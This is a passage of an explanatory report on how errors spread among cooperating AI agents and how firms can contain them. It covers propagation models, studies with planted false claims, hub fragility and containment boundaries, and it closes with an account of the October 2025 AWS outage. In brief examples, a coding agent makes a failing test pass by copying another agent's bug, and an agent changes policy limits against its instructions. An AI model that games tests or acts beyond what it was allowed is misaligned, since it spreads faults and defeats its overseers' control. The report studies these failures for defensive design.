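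Another 64 studies in the review examined firms' performance. In ten of them, organizations performed poorly when their structure did not match the work, and the common cause was premature modularization, or dividing a system into modules before anyone knows all the dependencies. Chrysler, for example, outsourced the Jeep Cherokee's windshield wipers with an explicit interface specification. The supplier misunderstood parts of it, the design failed, and the two firms started again with daily phone calls. An insurer that gives each unit its own agents and a form for handoffs could make the same mistake if the form omits something the next unit needs.

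A close match can also cause trouble when the technology changes. Firms that made equipment for printing computer chips had organized around the existing design and failed to see the advantages of new designs that combined the parts differently. Colfer and Baldwin call this the mirroring trap. In changing industries, they favour partial mirroring, in which a firm divides up the tasks but some people keep a knowledge of the whole system. All 20 studies of such firms reported good performance, but failures may be missing because researchers tend to study successful firms. For the insurer, partial mirroring would mean that somebody understands how claims, payments, underwriting and pricing fit together, even if no single agent can write to all four.

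This evidence applies only indirectly to AI agents. Colfer and Baldwin looked at links between people, and counted a task done by a machine as the work of whoever tends it. They explain mirroring as a way to save scarce human attention, so it may be less necessary for agents that can easily message hundreds of others. *The Specification Gap* (2026) extends Conway's law to coding agents, treating the set of agents as the organization and their shared specification as its communication. The analogy is reasonable, but the studies Colfer and Baldwin reviewed do not test it.

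### Mapping deployed agents

A firm has to know which agents it has before it can put them in a matrix. Nearly all the practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) agreed that they needed an inventory of agents that lists each one's owner, location and status. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a more detailed record for each agent, modelled on the lists of components that software suppliers publish. The record covers the agent's tools, the data it can reach, its credentials, its memory and the approvals it needs. An analyst could turn such records into a matrix by marking what each agent reads and which systems depend on what it writes. Comparing the records for two versions of an agent would also show whether it had gained access to another unit.

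A record of permissions shows only which links are possible. According to *Loosely-Structured Software* (Zhou, 2026), agents form connections while they run, based on what a message or document means, whereas ordinary programs have most of their connections written in the code. An analyst therefore needs logs of what the agents read and wrote, which may be hard to get for agents built on an outside vendor's platform. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes such an agent as a joint product of the platform and the business customer, neither of which can fully see what the other contributed.

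Written descriptions of a system can be wrong from the start. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, studied the files in which developers describe a software project to coding agents. They checked 184 rules about which parts of the code may use which others, such as a rule that user-facing code must never import server code. The code already broke 33 of these rules (18%) on the day developers wrote them, and nearly all of the 33 stayed broken. Statements about where files and folders were had a much lower estimated error rate of 2.2%. The rules often described the structure developers wanted rather than the structure the code had. A firm's official list of interfaces may have the same weakness.

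### Coupling in code that agents write

Agents also change a firm's coupling when they write its software, and the evidence so far is mixed. Ghimire and Damian compared 7,480 commits (saved sets of code changes). Commits made with an agent's help broke a dependency rule 0.29% of the time, compared with 0.16% for other commits. There were only 14 violations in total, so the difference could easily be chance. Ghimire and Damian also cite a controlled study in which more capable models tended to write more bloated and more tightly coupled code, even with detailed instructions.

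Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, followed 74 open-source Java projects that had adopted coding agents and 77 similar projects that had not. They counted structural faults such as circular dependencies and components with unusually many incoming and outgoing links. In the six months after adoption, the number of faults hardly changed (+1.1%, well within chance), while the amount of code grew by 12.8%. Faults per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, but only because there was more code. The effect on density was still growing after six months, so the number of faults could still catch up with the code later.

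Total counts can also fail to show how a single change causes damage. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), agents built whole software projects, and the researchers traced why features that had worked stopped working. In multi-agent runs, 15 of the 22 breaks with a traceable cause came from edits to code that every input passed through. Typically, an agent added an error check for one feature, and the check rejected valid inputs for others. Single-agent runs had 15 such breaks out of 27, so the problem does not require a team. After 14 of the 15 edits in the multi-agent runs, the agent ran its own tests, but none of those tests used an input that the new check rejected.

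Even good tests may reveal little about how software is structured. In *The Code of Theseus* (2026), agents rebuilt 29 software libraries, sometimes with documents describing the original requirements and architecture. With the documents, agents divided the code into modules significantly more like the original ones, but the number of tests the code passed did not change significantly. An insurer could therefore accept agent-written software that passes every test without knowing whether changing the claims code could affect the pricing code. It would have to map the dependencies to find out.

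## When an error dies out and when it spreads through a group of agents

A dependency map shows where an error could go, but not how likely it is to get there. An agent may ignore a false claim in a message, or accept it and correct it later. Whether the error spreads depends on how readily agents accept and drop false claims, and on how the agents are linked.

### Accepting a claim and dropping it

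Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how a single false claim moves through a group of agents in rounds. An agent holds the claim if it states or relies on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it. In each round, an agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ, and an agent that does not hold it picks it up with probability β from each neighbour that does. An agent's neighbours are the agents whose output it reads.

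Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i holds the claim. Neighbour j passes it on with probability βsⱼ and fails to with probability 1 − βsⱼ. Xie and colleagues treat the neighbours as independent, which is doubtful for agents that run on the same model. With independence, the chance that every neighbour fails is the product of these terms, so after one round:

new sᵢ = (1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − product of (1 − βsⱼ) over all neighbours j]

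The first part is the chance that the agent held the claim and kept it. The second is the chance that it did not hold the claim but picked it up.

While the claim is still rare, every s is small and the product of any two is negligible. The equation then becomes:

new sᵢ ≈ (1 − δ)sᵢ + β × (sum of sⱼ over all neighbours j)

The pattern of links now matters only through its spectral radius ρ (rho), the largest eigenvalue of the table of links. If every agent starts with the number 1, and at each step its number is replaced by the sum of its neighbours' numbers, the spectral radius is the factor by which the numbers grow per step in the long run. If every agent has four neighbours, the numbers go from 1 to 4 to 16, and the radius is 4. If some agents have more neighbours than others and all links run both ways, the radius lies between the average and the largest number of neighbours.

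Each round therefore multiplies the number of agents that hold the claim by about 1 − δ + βρ. The claim spreads if this factor is above 1, that is, if βρ exceeds δ. Epidemic models have the same kind of threshold.

### The insurer above and below the threshold

If the insurer's agents have a β of 0.05 and a δ of 0.3, an error spreads when the spectral radius is above 0.3 / 0.05 = 6.

| Links among the 20 agents | Spectral radius | βρ | Change per round while the error is rare |
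|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent linked to every other | 19 | 0.95 | +65% |
| Two separate pairs of units | 9 | 0.45 | +15% |
| Four separate units | 4 | 0.20 | −10% |

When every agent is linked, an erroneous claim that starts in one agent reaches an average of about seven agents after five rounds. The average levels off at about twelve, because agents keep dropping the claim as others pick it up. About one such claim in five would still die out early by chance. When the agents are split into four separate units, the expected number holding the claim halves about every seven rounds.

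The middle row is closest to how the insurer works, because its claims and payments units depend heavily on each other. If the ten agents in those units read one another's output as freely as colleagues in a single unit do, an error that would have died out within claims spreads through both units.

The units also need some contact with the rest of the company. Suppose a link between agents in different units passes on a claim at a fraction e of the normal rate. Each agent has four colleagues and 15 outsiders, so the spectral radius is 4 + 15e. The radius reaches 6 when e is 2/15, or about 0.13. At that value, an agent would accept a false claim from a given outsider about once in 150 rounds.

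This limit depends on the size of the company as well as the strength of each link. In a company with 100 units of five agents, each agent has 495 others outside its unit, and the limit on e falls to about 0.4%. A link weak enough to be safe in a small company may therefore be too strong in a large one that uses it everywhere.

Gilarranz and colleagues (2017) tested this kind of containment on living populations in *Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact in experimental metapopulations*. They kept small arthropods in linked habitats, disturbed one local population and measured the effect within and between modules. The modular structure buffered populations outside the disturbed module. In their computer model, modular networks supported fewer animals without disturbances, but the protection outweighed this loss when there was even a small local disturbance. The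 comparison with agents is loose because a migrating animal leaves its old habitat, while an agent that passes on a claim usually keeps it.

### How often agents drop a claim

The insurer's δ of 0.3 looks optimistic. Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ by planting a meaningless codeword in groups of five agents and counting how many agents repeated it over five rounds. Across four patterns of links, β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, but δ ranged only from 0 to 0.025.

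With these values, even an isolated unit is far above the threshold. A network of five agents that all read one another has a spectral radius of 4, so βρ is 1.48 even at the lowest β. The correction rate δ is a probability and can't exceed 1, so no value of δ could stop the early spread inside the unit.

These estimates may not be typical of office work, because a codeword is neither true nor false, so an agent has no reason to drop it. Each fit also chooses two parameters to match only four points on a curve, and starts all five agents at the group's average, which discards the information about where the codeword began. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to logs of deliberately planted false claims, δ was again no higher than 0.02, but the predictions were typically off by about 17 percentage points. Two other fits gave δ values of 0.08 and 0.10. All of these values are well below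 0.3, and in every group with two-way links βρ was far larger than δ.

If δ is close to zero, weak links between units delay an error without stopping it, as the thick walls did in Simon's building. Suppose that β is 0.37, agents never drop a claim, and all five agents in the claims unit hold the same false claim. If the 75 links from them to the other 15 agents have 1% of the normal strength, the claim has about a 24% chance of crossing in a given round, so it stays in the unit for an average of four rounds. At 0.1%, it stays for about 37. That could be plenty of time if a round lasts a day, but almost none if the agents exchange messages every few seconds.

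### Errors in a one-way chain

The threshold fails completely for agents in a line, where each reads only the output of the one before. When the procedure for finding the spectral radius is applied to a line of five, the first agent's number becomes 0 after one step, because it reads no other agent's output. The second agent's number becomes 0 after two steps, and all five are 0 after five steps. The spectral radius is therefore zero, so βρ can never exceed δ, however readily the agents accept false claims.

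Errors still travel along such chains. Xie and colleagues tested four patterns, including a one-way chain that they call "layered". Its β was 0.92, and about 92% of the agents had the codeword by the end. They give threshold values only for other patterns and do not discuss the chain's radius of zero. Their full equation still works for a chain, because only the shortcut fails.

The shortcut measures whether an error can persist by travelling around loops. A chain has no loops, but an error can still reach every agent on its way to the end. With a β of 0.92, it passes all four handoffs at the first attempt 72% of the time. Propagation cost is therefore a better guide than the threshold for one-way work, because it counts every part an error can reach, with or without loops.

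### Which errors agents catch

Xie and colleagues also planted a false claim in groups of agents built with six software frameworks. They put the claim, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in one agent's standing instructions. In five of the frameworks, every agent ended up relying on it, and in the sixth, LangChain, 89.2% did. Some groups had an agent that reviewed the others' work, but this did not reliably stop the error.

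Each group had only three or four agents. The way the error entered made a large difference. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, with nothing to make it look official. The claim rarely reached the final output, although in one combination of framework and task it did in 47% of runs. The two tests used different tasks and measures, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, a wrong number in an agent's instructions or in a trusted record is probably more dangerous than the same number in a passing remark.

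Errors can shrink as agents pass work along. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three agents write about ten subjects, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. They scored each text from 0 to 1 for unsupported or false claims. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. From one agent to the next, 35.2% of the tracked claims were corrected versions of earlier errors, and only 7.3% were errors that had become worse. The revisions also removed some true material, and factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

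Part of this improvement comes from the choice of models. The first agents' average score is identical to GPT-5.3's, and the third agents' average is identical to LLaMA-3-70B's, so each model apparently always had the same place in the chain. In a further test that changed the order, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it went last and 0.42 when it went first. The agents seem to have corrected one another, but by less than the main result suggests.

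The two studies differ in whether the agents' training data covered the relevant facts. A language model is trained on a lot of text about photosynthesis and can recognize a mistake about it, but nothing in its training data shows whether a company has moved a data source. Most of the insurer's errors, such as the misread contents limit, also involve facts that the training data doesn't cover.

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) traces errors through three roles. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor worked on the problem with the planner's answer in view, and a critic reviewed the result. All three saw the question. In two such pipelines, the planner, GPT-4o, gave 213 wrong answers to 526 exam questions, but only 84 final answers were wrong, so the later agents corrected at least 129. Seeing the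 original question helps later agents only if they can solve it, and they did much worse on logic puzzles, where the planner gave 162 wrong answers and 136 final answers were wrong.

Barrak also compared simple handoffs with structured ones, in which each agent's output had to follow a consistent format and pass validation. With structured handoffs, accuracy on programming questions rose by as much as 36 percentage points, from 61% to 98%, for a pipeline made entirely of Claude models. The gain on the logic puzzles was never more than 4 points. The structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model.

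A group below the threshold can still fail, because the spread model covers only false claims that pass from one agent to another, and many failures are of other kinds. As Xie and colleagues summarize it, the MAST taxonomy of Cemri and colleagues draws on more than 1,600 recorded runs and sorts failures into 14 kinds, in three categories: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak verification. For example, agents may misunderstand their roles or repeat the same step without making progress.

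### Hierarchies and hub agents

Studies of hierarchies appear to contradict each other. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a group's performance fell when one of its agents was made to produce errors. The average drop was 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in groups whose agents all talked to one another, and 23.7% in one-way chains. But Xie and colleagues found hierarchies extremely fragile when the error began with a hub, an agent that many others report to or take instructions from.

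They tested two frameworks in which a supervising agent gives tasks to workers and collects the results:

| Framework | Spread from the hub | Spread from a worker |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

A hierarchy protects well against a faulty worker but badly against a faulty supervisor, which explains most of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues never made the agent at the top faulty. In one of their hierarchies, the faulty agent was a debater whose arguments went to a judge, and in the other it was a solver whose work went to a critic. Their result resembles the right-hand column of the table, where the error also began below the top and mostly stayed there.

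Huang and colleagues attribute the protection against faulty workers to the agent at the top, which sees several answers to the same sub-task and can notice when one differs. If the insurer's supervisor receives five reports on five different claims, it has no such answers to compare. To get the same protection, the insurer would have to give some claims to two agents.

The exact percentages from Huang and colleagues deserve some caution. They tested only two systems for each structure, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. One of the two chains and one of the two groups in which everyone talked did only programming, the task that errors damaged most. Both hierarchies did all four tasks, including translation, where errors did little harm. This difference in tasks probably makes hierarchies look somewhat better than they are.

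Xie and colleagues attribute the weakness of hubs to the pattern of links, but the pattern explains only part of it. In a star with a supervisor at the hub, three workers, and equally strong links, their model implies that an error from the supervisor should have about 1.7 times the early effect of one from a worker. The measured ratios were 10.3 and 6.3. One likely reason is that the links are not equally strong in both directions, because workers treat the supervisor's messages as instructions to carry out, while the supervisor treats theirs as results to assess.

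A hub can also undo the separation between units by concentrating contact in one agent. If one claims agent in the insurer's four separate units exchanges messages with all 15 agents in the other units, the spectral radius rises from 4 to about 6.7, even though the other 19 agents still have few links. That is just above the limit of 6 set by a β of 0.05 and a δ of 0.3, so errors begin to spread through the company. If the insurer divided the same amount of contact evenly among all 150 possible links between units, the radius would be only 5.5 and errors would die out.

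### Uneven links in shared code

*A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) finds the same effect of uneven links among coding agents, which may never exchange a message but edit the same files. In the model, two changes to a codebase are linked if they are open at the same time and modify a common file. A fault crosses each link with probability q.

Suppose one agent rewrites a billing function and wrongly leaves out the last day of each period. A second agent, still working on the same file, finds that its test now fails and makes it pass by leaving out the last day in its own function too. Undoing the first change no longer repairs the software, because the second function now contains the same error.

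A fault keeps spreading if each faulty change passes it on to more than one other on average. The average number of changes linked to each change is a poor guide to whether this happens, because a fault that follows links tends to arrive at changes with many links. Russo therefore uses the mean excess degree κ (kappa), which is the average number of further links that a fault finds when it arrives. If k is the number of links that a change has, then:

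κ = (average of k² − average of k) / average of k

In a large network with randomly placed links, the fault spreads when q is above a threshold of 1/κ.

If ten changes form a ring, each linked to two others, the average number of links is 2 and κ is 1, so a fault could never keep spreading in a large network of this type. If instead one large change is linked to the nine others, which have no links among themselves, the average falls to 1.8 but κ rises to 4. In a large network with the same mix of links, a fault would spread if q were above 25%.

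Russo applied the formula to 33,105 changes that agents had submitted to 2,731 public codebases. Most codebases had no overlapping changes. But in 13 of them the threshold was below 5%, and these 13 contained 42.5% of all the changes. If the links in those codebases were random, a fault that crossed one link in twenty would keep spreading.

The study measures opportunities for faults to spread, and nobody yet knows how often they do. Russo did not observe any faults crossing between changes, so the real value of q could be well below 5%. The links cover seven months of history, during which one change had links to 731 others, although no codebase ever had more than 139 changes open at once. A fault also cannot pass to a change that closed before the fault appeared.

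### How many links a group needs

Fewer links between agents give both errors and correct information fewer routes to spread. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, measured both effects with six GPT-3.5 agents answering general-knowledge questions. They forced one agent to give a wrong answer on 500 questions that the group had answered correctly, then gave one agent the right answer on 500 that the group had got wrong. They repeated this with different numbers of links and recorded how often the group's answer changed.

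A wrong answer had up to 19% less effect when the agents were linked in a chain, the pattern with the fewest links, than when they had every possible link. But having every possible link also raised the effect of a right answer by 10.5% compared with the chain. The group answered the most questions correctly with a moderate number of links. None of the patterns had loops, so each had a spectral radius of zero, and the threshold of Xie and colleagues could not have distinguished between them.

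Shen and colleagues found that the chain was the safest pattern, while Huang and colleagues found that it was the worst, probably because their agents divided the work differently. Shen's agents all received the same question, so an agent could ignore a wrong answer from the previous one and work out its own. In Huang's chains, each agent did a different step. If the programmer wrote faulty code, the tester that came next had no other version to use.

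Work at the insurer is mostly of the second kind, because payments does not reassess a claim before paying it. The insurer can therefore expect little of the protection that Shen and colleagues found in chains, unless it enables later agents to redo or check the earlier step. Shen and colleagues suggest giving accurate agents many links and error-prone agents few, but a firm can do this only if it knows beforehand which agents are accurate.

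### Checking claims on the way

A firm can also keep the links and lower β, the chance that a false claim gets through. Xie and colleagues built software that sits between agents and splits each message into single claims. It compares each claim with those it has already confirmed, and if one contradicts them, it returns the message to the agent that wrote it. Depending on the setting, it can also look up uncertain claims in a reference source.

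Averaged over three frameworks and several kinds of planted error, the layer's fastest setting kept the error out of the final output in 89% of runs and its strictest setting in 94%. Asking each agent to review its own message before sending it kept the error out in only 32%. In the worst combination of framework and error, the fastest setting succeeded in 58% of runs. The strictest setting used about 2.7 times as much computation per successful run as the fastest. The layer checked against a knowledge base that Xie and colleagues had built, so it would probably work less well in a firm without reliable records to check against.

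The layer helped only when it blocked messages. When Xie and colleagues left the checks on but removed the blocking, the success rate fell to 3.1%, about the same as with no layer. Rahman (2026) found a similar gap between detection and repair in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*. A model processed 60 consumer-complaint cases in three stages, using evidence that Rahman had deliberately shortened, removed in part or made contradictory. Among the outputs that software could read, the audit stage flagged the damaged evidence every time, but the later escalation stage never recovered a successful result. This was a single run with one model, but the result is consistent with the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, in which agents noticed errors without correcting them.

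Even with the checks and blocking, the groups stayed above the spread threshold. In one group with a supervisor, the fastest setting reduced β from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents holding the false claim at the end fell from 80% to 18%. But the fitted δ was zero, so βρ still exceeded δ. The same was true of the strictest setting and of a second group where all the agents talked to one another. According to the model, the error was still spreading when the runs ended, but much more slowly.

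## What makes a containment boundary hold

The software that checked claims between agents in Xie and colleagues' experiments is a containment boundary that limits what content can cross. Other boundaries limit how much crosses, how fast it moves, what authority it carries, or whether its effects are permanent. Engineers have built such limits into computer systems for decades, and cloud companies publish accounts of how some of them failed.

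### Hidden decisions and narrow privileges

A firm first has to decide where to draw a boundary. For software, the computer scientist David Parnas proposed in 1972 that designers list the decisions that are difficult or that are likely to change, and build each module to hide one of them from the rest. Engineers call this information hiding. The blog post *On the criteria to be used in decomposing systems into modules* (2016) quotes the conclusion of Parnas's paper, which says it is "almost always incorrect" to start dividing a system from a flowchart of its steps.

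An insurer that divided work by the steps in a flowchart might use one agent to open a claim, another to check coverage and another to approve payment. All three might need to know where a policy's limits are listed, so a new policy form could confuse them all. If a single program read the policies and supplied the limits to the agents, only that program would have to change with the form. This approach, called information hiding, contains changes better than it contains errors. If the program misreads the form, every agent that relies on it receives the same wrong limit.

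Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, dealt more directly with damage. Their best-known principle is least privilege, which means that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. They were writing mainly about intruders, but the chief benefit they gave was that it limits the harm from an accident or error. Several of their other principles also apply to agents:

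- **Fail-safe defaults:** the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. If someone forgets a rule, an agent can't do its work and staff soon notice. If the system instead listed forbidden actions, a forgotten entry would let the agent do too much, perhaps without anyone noticing.
- **Complete mediation:** the system checks every access to every object. Designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since.
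- **Separation of privilege:** an important action needs two keys, held by different people or programs.
- **Least common mechanism:** users share as little machinery as possible, because anything they share is a potential path between them.

The claims agent used an administrator credential once a year to archive policies, which violated the principle of least privilege. A safer credential would work only on expired policies, and someone in underwriting would also have to approve the archiving.

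### Five things a boundary can limit

The table gives a mechanism for each kind of limit and an example from the insurer.

| What the boundary limits | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of content | Fixed-format handoff with checks | Payments accepts only a form and compares the limit on it with underwriting's copy of the policy |
| Amount | Quota | Payments sends at most $500,000 a day without a person's approval |
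| Speed | Delay or circuit breaker | Every payment waits 24 hours before it leaves |
| Authority | Narrow credential | Claims agents can correct addresses in the policy record but not limits |
| Permanence | Checkpoint and rollback | The insurer saves the policy record every night and can restore it |

A form alone did not catch the wrong contents limit, so the table adds a comparison with underwriting's copy. Xing and Lin suggest another check, in which an agent acts on a model's output only if the model's confidence is high enough, and otherwise passes the case to a person. But Reid and colleagues note that language models frequently misstate their confidence, so an agent that confidently misread a policy would pass this check.

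Quotas limit the loss even if nobody knows what has gone wrong. Suppose the insurer normally pays out $300,000 a day. If its agents begin overpaying on Saturday morning and nobody checks until Monday, the quota in the table limits the weekend's payments to $1 million. But an error that adds less than $200,000 a day would never reach the quota and could continue for months.

A delay, such as the one the walls provide in Simon's building, helps only if someone acts during it, but a circuit breaker works automatically. This software stops all traffic on a link after a set number of failures, then lets a little through after a pause to test whether the problem is over. Suppose the insurer checks a random tenth of its payments just after they leave, and the breaker stops payments when the check finds a second wrong one. On average, 20 wrong payments will have left by then, whatever the error rate.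 If each is $50,000 too high, the loss is $1 million. Checking every payment would reduce it to $100,000. However, many breakers count only recent failures, so a rare error may never trigger them.

Credentials limit an agent's authority more reliably than instructions do. A claims agent told not to change policy limits may change them anyway, but if its credentials don't permit the change, the database will reject it. If an agent sometimes needs to take an action, the harness around the model can require a person to approve it each time.

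Rollback means restoring a saved copy, or checkpoint, from before an error. Xing and Lin list it among the open research problems for groups of agents, and the insurer's policy record is an example of why. Suppose a wrong limit enters the record on Tuesday and underwriting sends renewal offers based on it on Wednesday. Restoring Monday night's copy on Thursday corrects the limit but doesn't recall the offers, and it erases every correct change made since then. Rollback therefore works best if the insurer holds letters and payments until it has checked the records they are based on.

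### Cells: dividing by customer

The insurer's units divide its work by function, but a firm can also divide work by customer. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing services to other companies, does this in many of its own systems. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) compares the method to a ship's bulkheads, the walls that confine flooding to one compartment. Each cell is a self-contained copy of a service that serves only some of the customers. If ten cells share the work equally and one fails, 90% of requests are unaffected.

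Cells make it less likely that all customers lose service at once, but they do not by themselves reduce the average damage. Suppose a single large system has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, and so does each of ten independent cells. On average, 1% of customers lose service either way. With the single system, there is a 1% chance that everyone does. With cells, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one cell fails but only a 0.4% chance that two or more do. AWS argues that cells also fail less often and recover faster, because engineers can test a cell of fixed size at its full load. They can also install new software in one cell first and roll it back if it fails.

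The insurer could arrange its twenty agents in five cells, each with one agent from every unit and a fifth of the customers. An error could still spread from claims to the policy record and then to underwriting, as the wrong contents limit did, but it would affect only 20% of customers. Pricing is hard to divide this way because it needs loss data from all customers to set rates. AWS accepts that some work has to cross cells, but warns that such dependencies can quickly eliminate the benefit of using cells.

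All cells also share a router, the software that sends each request to the right cell. Because a fault in the router can affect every cell, AWS advises making it as simple as possible and keeping complex business logic out of it. By that standard, an AI agent would make a poor router. AWS also says it did not design cells to protect against the failure of something they all depend on.

### Shuffle sharding

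Cells separate customers into fixed groups, so one customer's harmful request can still cut off service to everyone else in the same cell. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* describes a way to reduce the number of customers affected. Suppose a service has eight servers, and one customer sends a request that crashes any server that handles it. If the customer can use all eight, the request crashes them one after another. If the service divides the servers into four fixed pairs, the request crashes one pair, and a quarter of customers lose service.

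Shuffle sharding instead gives customers different, overlapping pairs. Eight servers form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possible pairs. If many customers are spread evenly among them, the crash of one pair affects the others as follows:

| Servers lost from a customer's pair | Number of pairs | Share of customers |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 3.6% |
| One | 12 | 42.9% |
| Neither | 15 | 53.6% |

Shuffle sharding limits how many customers a failure affects by assigning each customer a small combination of servers. With eight servers and two per customer, there are 28 possible pairs, so if one pair fails, only 1 customer in 28 loses service completely. AWS uses this method in Route 53, its DNS service, which gives each customer four of 2,048 virtual servers. That allows about 730 billion combinations, enough for AWS to ensure that no two customers share more than two servers.

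The 43% of customers who lose one server keep their service only if their software tries the other one, as AWS's earlier article *Shuffle Sharding* states. This works when a server crashes, because the customer's software detects that it got no answer. An AI agent with corrupted memory usually still answers. If the eight servers were claims agents and two of them began to misread policies, no one would know to try a different agent. A quarter of all answers would be wrong, just as with fixed pairs, but the wrong answers would reach 46% of customers instead of 25%. Shuffle sharding therefore suits agents only if something detects their errors.

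### Three conditions for containment

These mechanisms differ greatly, but the same argument applies to all of them. A boundary contains a failure only if it meets three conditions:

- **Coverage:** it covers every channel that the failure could use. Otherwise the failure can go around it.
- **Independence:** it works without the part that failed. Otherwise the boundary fails at the moment the firm needs it.
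- **Speed:** it acts before the failure has crossed. A limit that is always in force meets this condition automatically, while a circuit breaker or a human reviewer has to react in time.

A boundary needs full coverage because a persistent error gets many chances to cross through any channel left open. Covering nine channels out of ten is better than covering none, but if an error has a 10% chance each day of passing through the tenth, it has a 90% chance of crossing within 22 days. A firm can achieve full coverage without listing every channel by using fail-safe defaults, which block everything except the channels it chooses to open.

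### The AWS outage of October 2025

One of the largest recent cloud failures tests these conditions. AWS runs its services in separate geographical areas called Regions, each with several physically separate sites. Late on October 19, 2025, its database service DynamoDB failed in the Northern Virginia Region. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that disruption for customers lasted about 14.5 hours and that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. The fullest account, AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, comes from the company responsible.

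Other programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory, which translates a service's name into the addresses of its servers. One AWS program, the Planner, writes plans that specify which addresses to list. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run at separate sites and enter these plans in the directory. The failure began with an unlucky sequence of events:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one, then ran into unusually long delays.
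2. Another Enactor entered a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The delayed Enactor, relying on its earlier check, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The other Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now in use, and so left DynamoDB's directory entry empty.

The delayed Enactor acted on the result of a check that was out of date by then. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against this mistake in their principle of complete mediation, although they were writing about permissions.

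New connections to DynamoDB failed immediately. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, used DynamoDB to keep a lease on each of its physical machines. Each lease was a record that had to be renewed every few minutes. As leases expired, EC2 could no longer start new virtual servers on those machines. Engineers restored the directory after 2 hours and 37 minutes. EC2 then tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out before they finished, and the retries added to the queue. The engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited incoming work and restarted machines, and all leases were back three hours after the directory was repaired.

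By then a backlog of network settings had built up, so new virtual servers started without working connections. The load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, ran health checks on them and repeatedly removed and restored healthy capacity. This disrupted Lambda, which runs customers' programs on demand, and Amazon's call-centre service. Most services were back to normal by 2:20 in the afternoon, nearly 12 hours after the original fault was fixed.

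*CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) studies failures that become self-sustaining by replicating themselves as they spread. EC2's lease renewals fit this description because they kept failing after the original cause was gone. Once a failure sustains itself, a boundary has to reduce the load as well as block the original error.

### Which boundaries held

The boundary between Regions mostly held. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other Regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Virginia were delayed. But Redshift, a data-analysis service, had what AWS calls a defect. In every Region, it relied on a login system in Virginia to look up users' groups. For about an hour and a half, customers worldwide could not run Redshift queries with logins from that system. Customers with logins stored in Redshift itself were unaffected.

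Virtual servers that were already running also kept working, because they needed nothing from DynamoDB. AWS's guide to cells calls this static stability, meaning that a system continues with what it has when a dependency fails. The three Enactors lacked this independence. Separate sites protected them against a power cut, but they all worked on the same plans, and once those were inconsistent, none of them could repair the directory. The engineers also had to restore some of their internal tools before they could continue the recovery. An insurer would have the same problem if its staff could stop the agents only through a dashboard that the agents had crashed.

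The failure of AWS's support site is especially relevant to AI agents because it was caused by a wrong answer, which is a more common failure in language models than a missing one. The site switched to another Region as planned, and AWS had designed it to bypass its account-information system if that system didn't respond. But the system responded with invalid information, which the design didn't account for, and the site blocked legitimate customers.

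Reacting faster would not have stopped the first step, since new connections failed immediately. The leases gave EC2 more time, but they gradually expired while engineers were still repairing the directory. The load balancers made things worse by reacting quickly to faulty health checks. They took entire sites out of service until engineers switched off the automatic response. AWS has since said it will limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove in this way.

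The outage therefore supports the view that the three conditions are necessary, but it shows that they are not sufficient. A boundary that has to react must also react to the right signal. Since no signal is perfect, a firm should limit what the boundary can do, as AWS plans to do with its load balancers. For example, an insurer's circuit breaker could stop large payments but let small ones through, so that a false alarm would not leave every customer unpaid.

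### Failures between systems that work correctly

A mismatch between two systems can cause a failure at their boundary even when each works as intended. Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Fail through the Cracks*, attributed 11 of 55 incidents at Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud services to such mismatches. Those 11 incidents lasted a median of 106 minutes, and eight of them disrupted other services too. The public reports gave few details, so the researchers had to use judgment to classify the incidents.

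In one of these incidents, a monitoring program that was no longer registered reported that Google's user-ID service was using zero resources. The quota system treated zero as the expected load and cut the service's quota, which caused an outage that affected YouTube and Gmail.

Tang and colleagues examined 120 failures in interactions between open-source software systems. In one, a storage system recorded the size of compressed files as −1, and a program that read them stopped because it required sizes to be zero or more. Both rules were reasonable, but they were incompatible. Of the 120 failures, 61 concerned the data that systems exchanged. Of these, 35 involved tables, 18 files, and eight data streams, while none involved simple name-value pairs.

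Tang and colleagues concluded that complicated formats are more error-prone. That is plausible, but they did not count how often systems used each format, so tables may have more failures partly because they are more common. The insurer should keep handoff forms short and define what unusual values mean. For example, a contents limit of 0 could mean that the policy excludes contents or that an agent did not find the limit.

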